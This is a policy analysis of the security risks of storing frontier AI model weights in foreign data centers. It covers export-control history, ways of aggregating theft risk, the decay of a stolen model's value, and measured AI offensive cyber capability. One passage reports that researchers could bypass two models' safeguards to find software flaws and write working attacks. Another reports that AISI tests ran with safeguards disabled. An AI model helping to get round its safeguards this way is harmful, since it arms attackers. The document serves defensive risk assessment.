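The same rule rationed AI chips, and most of its detail was about them. By default, each middle country could import chips with a total processing performance (the bureau's measure of computing power) of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If a country's government gave satisfactory security assurances, the bureau could double the limit.

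Large companies from the United States and favored countries could apply for a status that let them build data centers in most of the world. Companies with this status could put no more than 25 percent of their computing power outside the favored group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

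The 7 percent limit per country made sense for chips, because it reduced how many any one host could seize, but not for weights, because even a small site holds a full copy. It could even have increased the risk of theft. A company that wanted to use its full 25 percent would have had to spread it over at least four middle countries. If it served its best model from each, it would have had to protect the weights against four governments and four sets of local staff instead of one.

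### What the sorting measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for the favored group of countries. A country's government had to have measures to prevent diversion of advanced technology. The country also had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the United States shares with its allies and partners.

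The first criterion is partly about security but mainly about customs controls and resale. The second is about alliance. Neither covers whether a country's security service can secretly order an operator to help, whether guards take bribes, or whether a war might reach the building. The bureau published no scores, so outsiders can't check how it applied the two criteria it named.

Other evidence shows that the list is a poor guide to the risk of theft. Spain and Italy, which were in the favored group, scored 56 and 54 in the 2024 Corruption Perceptions Index, where higher scores mean less perceived corruption. Singapore scored 84 and Luxembourg and Switzerland 81 each, but none of the three was in the group, even though Estonia trusts Luxembourg with its population register. South Korea was put in the group six weeks after its soldiers photographed the election commission's servers. Taiwan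 was also in it, although China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force.

Alliances with the United States don't fully explain the list either. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland, which is in NATO and hosts thousands of American troops. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are central to making advanced chips, which gave Washington a reason to favor them regardless of their security.

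A list like this shows a developer what the law allows. It is weak evidence of where thieves are likely to succeed, and it would make a poor security score because it reflects American foreign policy.

### Arguments over the rule

FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the rule took account of how AI was developing, what adversaries could do and what allies wanted from the technology. The bureau made a stronger argument for controlling weights in particular, saying that thieves can copy them and send them anywhere instantly, so a single diversion could be extremely harmful and very hard to contain. It also accepted that every copy abroad adds some risk, even in an allied country with strong export controls.

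The bureau could cite press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, but it had no comparable evidence of anyone diverting weights.

Industry objected at once. FedScoop quotes Jason Oxman, head of the trade group Information Technology Industry Council, as saying that the government had rushed the rule and that it would discourage the use of American technology. Ned Finkle of Nvidia said the rule would do nothing for American security and would control hardware already found in gaming PCs. Both had a commercial interest, and Finkle's point about gaming PCs is irrelevant to frontier weights.

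Governments outside the favored group had a better complaint. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said the European Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also protested. The rule treated Germany and Poland differently, which conflicted with the European Union's single market. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) also describes considerable resistance from allies.

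The Trump administration adopted these arguments when it dropped the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau said that the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and damaged relations with countries it relegated to "second-tier" status.

None of these objections concerned the storage conditions, which were probably the most useful part of the rule for protecting weights. A government could require a secure building for every foreign copy without dividing its allies into groups.

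### Deals in place of a list

According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the May 2025 announcement left older chip controls in force. Companies still needed licenses to send advanced chips to China and most of the Middle East. The US government could therefore decide case by case which Gulf data centers got American chips, and indirectly which could run American frontier models.

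Within days of the announcement, President Trump was in the Gulf to announce the agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That annual number is ten times the rule's default limit for the whole country through 2027, and each chip would be more powerful than an H100.

The public security terms give little detail. The Emirates promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion, and the Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centers. In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It said the approvals came with rigorous security and reporting requirements, but does not appear to have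 published them. The public statements about these agreements don't seem to mention model weights.

A term on weights might resemble an idea from Microsoft's earlier dealings with G42. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in 2024 that the company had considered a "vault within a vault", a physically separate, restricted-entry part of the data center for the chips and weights. Like other building security, it would help more against thieves and bribed staff than against the host government.

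Between January and May 2025, the United States went from rationing the United Arab Emirates' access to AI chips to treating the country as one of its main partners, although Emirati courts, police and surveillance law did not change noticeably. Having American companies rather than local operators run the sites does improve security, but the US government made this a term of a trade agreement, and outsiders cannot tell how carefully anyone assessed the risk of theft.

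The United States has relaxed its chip export rules even for members of the barred group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China and Macau with case-by-case review. An assessor who used the American list to measure danger would have rated China safer in January 2026 than in December 2025, although the change was unrelated to China's intelligence services.

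### The order on Fable and Mythos

The American government went much further in June 2026, when it restricted two models everywhere for about three weeks. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic then needed a license to export either model or release it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

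An American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use them to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June the department withdrew the requirement, and Fable 5 returned the next day with extra safeguards. According to Mondaq, Anthropic continued to offer Mythos 5 only to approved American institutions, and the government never published any of this in the Federal Register, its official journal.

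The letter relied on two legal grounds. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a license for a particular export because of an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in military intelligence use in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The bureau can send these notices, known as "is informed" letters, privately to a single company.

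The law firm Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, because the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries. Lawyers also disputed the larger claim that someone who types a question into a model and reads the answer has received an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote use of software isn't an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code.

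Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a reply the government might make, that customers can distill a model, so giving them access amounts to handing over the technology. The essay finds this reply weak because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, though with difficulty, and the export rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

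A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the requirement a week later, apparently before any court ruled on the argument.

A developer that stores weights abroad shouldn't rely much on these objections, because they concern people who never see the weights. According to the essay, access to the weights themselves probably does count as a release of technology, and sending a file of weights to a data center in Osaka is much closer to an ordinary export than answering a question from a user there. The government would still have to show that the weights are a kind of technology it may control, but it would avoid the hardest part of the dispute.

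As worded, the order required a license to send a copy to Canada just as it did to send one to Russia, so it did not rank countries. It also covered foreign people inside the United States unless they were permanent residents, including, for example, a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco. Officials were worried about what the models could do, which was the same wherever the weights were.

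For someone assessing a foreign site, the episode is evidence about the developer's home government. According to Mondaq, President Macron of France warned at a G7 lunch in June that economies building on American AI would suffer if the United States could switch it off overnight. A developer may choose a host country carefully and still lose service there because of a letter from the US government.

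### The chip rule of November 2026

The US government again named countries in November 2026, but only for chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

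Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the new rule formally removed the entry for model weights 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it. Sanctions and controls on military uses still apply, and the government could send another letter about a particular model. But no American rule now sorts countries by whether a developer may store frontier weights there.

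Katten says the rule also ended the program for approving trusted data centers. A government review of a foreign site's security would have given assessors useful evidence even without a ranking.

For chips, the new rule adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 other countries that already needed licenses. The bureau considers the five added countries an unacceptable diversion risk, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

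National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why Southeast Asia stood out. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand had become top importers of AI chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the chips appeared to be free to rent them there. This gives some support to the Biden administration's view that chips sent to middle countries could end up serving China.

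Singapore, one of the five, shows why chip diversion and weight theft need separate ratings. It is among the least corrupt countries, but it is also a trading center where a company can buy chips for someone else. Its role in trade is a reason to watch hardware shipments, but it is weak evidence of whether a developer's weights would be safe in a well-run building there.

The license requirement doesn't apply in the five countries if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier reports monthly, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. An American cloud company can therefore install chips in Johor without a license, and an American developer can load its best model onto them without seeking permission.

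Another part of the rule could help assessors indirectly, because it should make it easier for a developer to get a reliable list of a data center's tenants. Suppliers now need a license to send chips to any foreign data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China or another barred country. If the data center's operator doesn't disclose enough about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. Operators therefore have a strong reason to find out who owns their customers. A data center already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license if it wants to continue providing that much power to such companies.

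The bureau may have exceeded its powers. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control the remote use of chips and other controlled technology, and WilmerHale points out that the bureau went ahead without the authority it had seemed to think it needed. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law and will lapse unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill wouldn't restore a ranking for weights, because it covers remote use and not where a developer stores its own files.

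### The European Union, Britain and China

The European Union regulates how well developers protect model weights but doesn't appear to limit where they keep them. Its AI Act requires a developer of one of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, wherever its machines are. The law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this group. The EU's list of goods that need an export license does not seem to include model weights.

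The European Union does rank countries for personal data, and its method is closer to what a developer needs. The European Commission decides whether a country's law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Companies can send personal data to approved countries, which include Japan, Switzerland, Israel and Uruguay, without extra safeguards.

In 2015 and again in 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down an arrangement for sending data to the United States, Europe's most important ally, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to the data. A third arrangement has been in force since 2023.

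These decisions can help an assessor understand a host state's legal powers, because judges examined surveillance law without making exceptions for allies. But the decisions don't cover bribery, insiders or war, and what they say about surveillance concerns people's data rather than a company's secrets.

Britain has no ranking for weights either. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block a buyer from gaining control of sensitive assets, including valuable information, so they could probably stop a sale of weights to a hostile company. But the Act deals with who gains control of an asset, and a developer isn't selling the weights when it moves a copy to its own data center abroad.

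China may be able to stop developers from sending weights abroad. In 2020 it added technology for personalized recommendations to its list of restricted exports, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's algorithm. The restriction applies to every destination, so it doesn't rank countries. It is unclear whether the list covers large language model weights. Moonshot and other Chinese companies have published theirs, so Beijing has evidently not used the list to keep all weights in China.

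## Combining the factors into one assessment

No official list ranks countries by how secure they are for storing weights, so a developer choosing between two countries has to combine its own judgments about law, corruption, insiders and instability. How it combines them can change which country it rates as safer, even if everyone agrees on the individual scores.

### Average, worst factor or sum

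Suppose an assessor scores two fictional countries from 0 to 10 on legal power, corruption, insiders and instability, where higher is worse. Country A gets a 4 on every factor. Country B gets a 9 for instability and a 1 on each of the others.

To add the factors, the assessor has to turn each score into a yearly theft rate. Let a score of s mean a rate of

0.01% × 2ˢ

so that each extra point doubles the rate. A score of 1 then means 0.02 percent a year, a 4 means 0.16 percent and a 9 means 5.12 percent.

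| Method | Country A | Country B | Safer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 4 | 3 | B |
| Worst score | 4 | 9 | A |
| Sum of theft rates | 0.64% a year | 5.18% a year | A |

Averaging lets a good score on one factor make up for a bad score on another, even though a thief needs only one way in. Honest customs officers in country B would not stop soldiers from entering the data center during a coup. Averaging also treats the step from 8 to 9 as no more serious than the step from 1 to 2. If theft rates were proportional to scores, adding the rates would rank the countries in the same order as averaging the scores, so the two methods differ only in how much they assume each point raises the theft rate.

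Grading a country by its worst factor makes sense if thieves always use the easiest route and the other routes add no risk. But it gives B the same grade as a country with a 9 on every factor, whose rates would add up to 20.48 percent. It can also rank countries in the wrong order. A country with four 8s gets a better grade than B, although its total of 10.24 percent is about twice B's.

Adding the factor scores works if each factor gives thieves a separate route and any one route is enough. It goes wrong when a theft needs two of the factors at once, or when two scores reflect the same danger. A country whose government ignores its own courts might score badly on both legal power and insiders, so the assessor would count one threat twice.

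Even so, adding is the best of the three methods, because it requires the assessor to state how much worse a 9 is than a 4. The doubling rule is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it. A still has the lower total if each point raises the rate by only 16 percent instead of 100. A's total is also lower if the assessor has overrated B's instability by three points, since a 6 would still give B a total of 0.70 percent.

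The worst factor is still a useful shortcut. With four factors and the doubling rule, a country's total can be at most four times its largest rate, which is equivalent to adding two points to its worst score. If two countries' worst scores differ by at least two points, the country with the higher worst score therefore has the higher total. The assessor needs to add up the rates only when the worst scores are less than two points apart.

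Before adding B's 9, the assessor should also check how much of it concerns theft, since missiles mostly threaten computing capacity. If only a tenth of the 5.12 percent were a risk of theft, B's total would be 0.57 percent, and B would be slightly safer for weights than A.

### Problems with risk matrices

Many organizations instead use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity in which each cell has a priority, such as low, medium or high. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found little rigorous research on whether these grids improve decisions, and gave mathematical reasons to think they can make decisions worse.

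A risk matrix puts very different risks in the same cell. A cell for theft rates above 1 percent a year would hold both a country at 2 percent and one at 20. Cox calculated that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

A matrix can also rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Cox warns that when the more likely risks are less severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random. A careful developer creates this pattern by keeping its newest model in safe countries and sending only older models to riskier ones.

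Suppose a matrix rates the chance of theft as high if it exceeds 2 percent a year and the loss from a theft as high if it exceeds $2 billion. A site with the newest model has a 1.8 percent chance of theft and would lose $1.8 billion, for an expected loss of about $32 million a year. Both figures are below the thresholds, so the site gets a low priority. A site with an older model has a 3 percent chance of theft and would lose $0.5 billion, for an expected loss of $15 million a year. It gets a medium priority because its chance of theft is above the threshold. A developer that followed the matrix would spend its security budget on the site with the smaller expected loss.

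Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu think risk matrices can still help people discuss risks and tell high ones from low ones. A matrix is therefore reasonable for a first look at 30 countries, but it is a poor way to choose between the final two candidates.

### When thieves can choose

In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) object to the usual formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the damage. Engineers developed this kind of analysis for accidents, which happen regardless of what anyone predicted, but an attacker can investigate several targets before choosing one. The same objection applies to adding theft rates.

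In one example, an attacker can strike either of two cities, with a 30 percent chance of success in one and 60 percent in the other. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000. Under the standard analysis, the defender would put all the protection into the city where an attack is more likely to succeed.

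But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on that city would work, he will switch to the other city 40 percent of the time. Protecting only the likelier target would then save 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both lightly would save 576,000.

A low risk rating can therefore make a country more dangerous for storing weights. If a foreign intelligence service learns that a developer trusts country A and keeps its newest model there, the service has a reason to focus on A. Thieves can also change methods within a country. Eliminating bribery in A would lower its calculated total from 0.64 to 0.48 percent, but a thief who can't bribe a guard may threaten a technician instead.

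Brown and Cox recommend considering the range of probability estimates the attacker might act on, and choosing the option whose worst expected result is least bad. Suppose the plausible rates run from 0.3 to 2 percent for A and from 2.5 to 10 percent for B. A is the better choice whatever the attacker knows, so more research into the exact rates would be a waste of money. If the ranges overlapped, the developer would choose the country with the lower maximum rate.

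This is good advice for comparing countries, but an assessor can't use it to decide whether any of them is safe enough. The worst conceivable case is a top-priority operation by a very capable state, which might succeed anywhere, so the assessor still has to judge which cases are too unlikely to include.

### The argument against storing weights in a risky country

A theft rate doesn't tell a developer whether to accept the risk. The argument for refusing has four premises:

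1. Some countries add a real risk of theft.
2. Safeguards cannot remove that risk.
3. The expected loss from theft is greater than the gain from hosting there.
4. A safer site is available.

Some countries add a real risk to storing model weights, though nobody has measured how large it is. Soldiers have entered data centers in Myanmar and a government server room in South Korea, and several states can legally order operators to help them in secret. However, no public case links a stolen frontier model to the country that hosted it.

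RAND's design for highly secure sites is the best evidence that safeguards could remove the risk, but it doesn't suit most commercial service, and the host state still controls the land around the building. Confidential computing is cheaper and easier to find. At least two American cloud providers already offer it in countries including Brazil, India and South Africa, according to *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS. CNAS mainly wants it to protect customers' data from the provider, and it would still protect weights only weakly against physical attacks.

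The premise about safeguards is probably true, but it gives the argument little support because no safeguard removes all the risk at home either. The relevant question is whether the remaining risk is worth taking, which depends on the gain from hosting and the harm a theft would do.

### The gain from a site and the cost of a theft

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) gives some idea of the gain. This paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries and finds that speed matters most. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled.

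Large projects start fastest in the United Arab Emirates, where they take about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States. Without the effects of the war with Iran, an Emirati site is worth about 3.5 percent more than an American one in the model. On a $10 billion site that is $350 million, or about $29 million a year over the model's 12 years.

A developer can compare this with the added risk. Suppose that a foreign site offers the same gain of $29 million a year, but its theft rate is 4.54 percentage points higher than at home, which is the gap between countries A and B. The expected loss exceeds the gain if one theft would cost more than

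$29 million ÷ 0.0454 ≈ $640 million

A frontier developer's newest model is probably worth far more than that threshold. For a one-gigawatt site, the gain would be about ten times as large and the threshold about $6.4 billion, while the cost of a theft would stay the same, so the argument against hosting is strongest for small sites. The gap used here is invented, and nothing suggests that the Emirates resemble B.

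War can also eliminate the gain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an Emirati site would be worth 1.7 percent less than an American one if the war delayed construction by six months and moderately raised costs, and 7.8 percent less in their scenario of a longer war. They call their conclusions tentative, partly because companies keep much of the relevant data private.

The model assumes the same revenue in every country, but some customers must keep their data in their own country and won't buy a service that runs elsewhere. To serve these customers, the developer has to compare the cost of a theft with everything it would earn in that country.

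### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Stealing a model does less harm as the model ages, because anyone can eventually download one as good. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its capabilities index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

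Suppose the value of a stolen copy falls at a constant rate from its full amount on the model's release day to zero four months later. If a theft is equally likely on any day of the model's first year, a stolen copy is worth, on average, one-sixth of its release-day value. A developer that waited two months before sending the model to a risky country would avoid three-quarters of the expected loss there.

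The developer would give up some income by waiting, and a model probably earns most when it is new. But many customers in that country could use the new model from a data center elsewhere in the meantime, so a short delay would often cost the developer little.

Open models may be more than four months behind. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and concludes that the gap is almost twice as long as the public tests suggest. With an eight-month gap, the average stolen copy would keep a third of its full value, and a two-month wait would avoid only 44 percent of the expected loss. The gap also varies by skill. Open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

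How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on the best model it already has. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. A Chinese agency that stole a new American model might therefore gain more than four months.

Open models may also stop catching up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that may signal a turn away from open weights. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, stolen weights would keep their value longer.

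The simple model also assumes a single theft. An intruder who keeps access to a site can copy each new AI model on the day it arrives, when it is worth most. AI models lose value as they age, which is a good reason to send them to risky countries late, but it doesn't make sites there safe for a developer that keeps sending new ones.

### Whether a safer site is available

The developer's home country may not be much safer. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier AI companies in the United States. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, interviewed more than 100 specialists and visited data centers with former special forces soldiers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states regularly stole the weights of leading models.

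Most of the report's sources are anonymous and parts of it are redacted, so outsiders can't check the claims about stolen weights. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims about its security appeared outdated. But Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, also thought American AI companies' defenses were badly mismatched against Chinese attackers. He pointed out that criminal gangs had already hacked Nvidia, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable.

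If Harris and Harris are right, moving the weights to the United States won't make them safe. But most of the weaknesses they describe would also affect a foreign site, because it would use the same Chinese parts and the same developer's staff and network. An American site at least isn't subject to a foreign government's police or secret orders.

They want the United States to build new sites with security designed in, because companies can't add it properly later. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) uses their findings to argue for government-audited data centers and federal vetting of staff for the riskiest models. Both would be much easier to arrange in the United States than abroad.

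Building enough capacity at home is also hard. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that new American power projects in 2024 waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect to the grid, then another 35 months to begin operating. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive on average. Brookings reports that some counties have suspended new data center construction and that bills for statewide bans are advancing with bipartisan support.

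However, a developer without enough power to run all its chips at home doesn't have to send its newest weights wherever it sends chips. It can run the newest model at home and older ones abroad. It may also find a safer site in a third country. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Finland and Canada are stable democracies with little corruption, so a developer short of power at home has better options than a country like B.

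The argument is therefore strong against putting the newest model in a small site in a risky country, especially if nearby countries can serve the same customers. It is much weaker against using a large site in a stable country, or against hosting an older model that open models have nearly matched. Brookings likewise thinks the risks don't necessarily make foreign hosting unacceptable. Its later papers are supposed to identify where hosting would create too much exposure, but it does not appear to have published any yet.

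### What analysts recommend

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States and other democracies to build AI data centers together. They would work with the Gulf states but avoid relying on them too much, because of those states' ties to China and interest in surveillance, and because of the region's wars. Governments would give coalition members better export terms in return for adopting shared standards, for example on data center security. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) also favors partnerships abroad, and says that companies and politicians must rebuild Americans' trust in AI.

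A democratic government is probably less likely to seize a company's weights. But as with the AI Diffusion rule, the security standards would probably protect weights better than the list of members.

The Future Society's *What compute on European soil might buy Europe* (2026) takes no position on whether Europe should build a large share of the world's AI capacity. It sets out six open questions, including who would own the sites and whether Europe could build them fast enough. Another is about weights, since foreign companies, or the governments that license them, may refuse to place frontier weights in Europe at all if security falls below a certain level.

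Hosting might also give Europe leverage. Supporters hope that Europe could trade the use of its data centers for guaranteed access to frontier models, and that foreign companies would have more reason to follow its rules. A developer should count this leverage as a risk from the host state, although the risk is political pressure rather than theft.

For countries that aren't close American allies, IFP, an American think tank, recommends offering cloud services run by American companies, ideally instead of selling hardware alone. Having American operators would probably make theft harder. But if those services run closed models inside the country, the weights have to be stored there, which selling chips alone doesn't require.

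CNAS argues that governments should define sovereignty as "continuity under crisis" instead of control over where the machines are. In March 2021, a fire at the French company OVH's site in Strasbourg destroyed thousands of customers' data because the site had no backup elsewhere. After Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Emirates, local rules on where data must stay limited how much work could move abroad. CNAS would keep the most sensitive work in the country and spread the rest across several countries.

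Spreading a service over several countries protects it from fires and missiles, but each extra copy of the weights adds to the risk of theft. Nine sites in nine countries like A would have a combined local theft rate of 5.76 percent a year, which is higher than the rate for a single site in B. A developer can avoid most of this added risk by serving the model from a few sites and keeping encrypted spare copies at the others, with the keys held in another country and released only when a main site fails. The spare sites would need enough free chips to take over, which is expensive, but an older model could run on them in the meantime.

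## How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A new data center may take about two years to build, and the developer's assessment of the host country could be out of date before the first machine arrives. Events in the country, stronger attackers, a more valuable model and new rules can each change the risk, at very different speeds.

### Four causes of change

Conditions in a host country can change over years or within hours. Corruption among customs officers usually changes slowly, because it depends on pay, courts and habits. A government's intentions can change much faster, as in December 2024, when martial law in South Korea began and ended in one night.

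Attackers improve over months, as they get better tools.

Loading a more valuable model at a site immediately increases the potential loss from theft, even if nothing in the country has changed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. At that pace, a site that receives every new model gets a new target for theft about four times a year. Each model loses value over the following months as open models catch up.

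A rule that took years to write can take effect in a day, and some rules are soon withdrawn. The US government dropped the AI Diffusion rule four months after publishing it, and its export order on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. An assessor should check whether a new rule changes the risk of theft or only what the developer is allowed to do. A surveillance law can make theft easier, while an export license requirement usually doesn't.

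### How old a governance score is

The World Bank released the current Worldwide Governance Indicators in December 2025, with data up to 2024. The newest scores were already about 17 months old at release, counting from mid-2024. On 3 June 2026, the latest figure in the World Bank's *Rule of Law* (2025) was still for 2024, making it 23 months old. If the next edition comes out a year after the last one, the 2024 scores will be 29 months old when it replaces them.

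This gap isn't peculiar to one edition. The 2024 edition, which Kaufmann and Kraay describe, ended with data for 2023.

Transparency International published the 2025 edition of the Corruption Perceptions Index in February 2026, but some of its sources are much older. The African Development Bank compiled its ratings between September and November 2023, according to Transparency International's *CPI2025 Source Description*, and the edition reused one of the Bertelsmann Foundation's ratings from the year before.

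| Data | Period it describes or dates from | Age at publication | Age one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide Governance Indicators | Middle of 2024 | 17 months | 29 months |
| African Development Bank ratings in the Corruption Perceptions Index | Autumn 2023 | 28 months | 40 months |

Old sources also reduce the effect of a recent change on a country's score. Suppose the score averages ratings from eight sources, only four of which have published since a coup. If each of those four cuts its rating by 20 points, the score falls by only 10.

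This lag is acceptable when judging bribery, since a country's customs service probably hasn't changed much in two years. But it makes the scores useless as a warning of a coup or a purge of the courts.

### How fast attackers' tools are improving

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures how long a hacking task a model can complete by itself. It defines a task's length as the time a human expert would need, and then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

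In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the slower pace multiplies the length by 2.8 and the faster one by 5.9. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, used its own 291 tasks and found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, at a 50 percent success rate, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

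AISI's test can now barely measure the best models. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits how much text a model may process on each task to keep results comparable over time, but this understates what the models can do. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1 when the limit was five times as high.

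A model's capability can also increase sharply without a change in product name. In three of ten attempts, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. An assessor who waited for the next model release would have missed this.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an update, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building it and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

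Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the simulated network's research section in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

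The test was easier than a real attack because AISI switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. But it noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

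### What the tests mean for weights

AISI's results are about remote hacking, so they are a reason to raise the estimated risk of remote theft in every country, but they don't change which country is safer.

They do cast doubt on RAND's 2024 estimates of what weak attackers can achieve. RAND assumed that a professional opportunist (OC2) has a budget of up to $10,000, which would pay for 59 runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. Even an amateur with $1,000 could afford five. A host state with mediocre hackers could benefit in the same way.

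These attackers would need a model without working safeguards. OpenAI's public versions have safeguards and monitoring, but anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Decoder adds that the seven-month figure is less reliable because it comes from fewer tests. The NCSC expects open models with skills like Astra's during 2027, so an assessor can use today's frontier results to forecast what criminals will have next year.

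However, the theft rate doesn't necessarily double when task length doubles. None of these tests required a model to move a terabyte of weights out of a building undetected, and a physical limit on outgoing bandwidth constrains a better hacker just as much. Defenders can also use the models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems. It is therefore more sensible to re-estimate the remote theft rate than to multiply the old figure by 5.9.

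### Withdrawing the weights

When a country's rating falls, a developer can protect its weights far more quickly than it can replace the data center.

| Step | Time it takes | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sending new models | Minutes | Every model already there |
| Withhold or destroy the site's keys | Minutes | Weights in the memory of running machines |
| Erase the copies and restart the machines | Minutes to hours | Copies that nobody listed |
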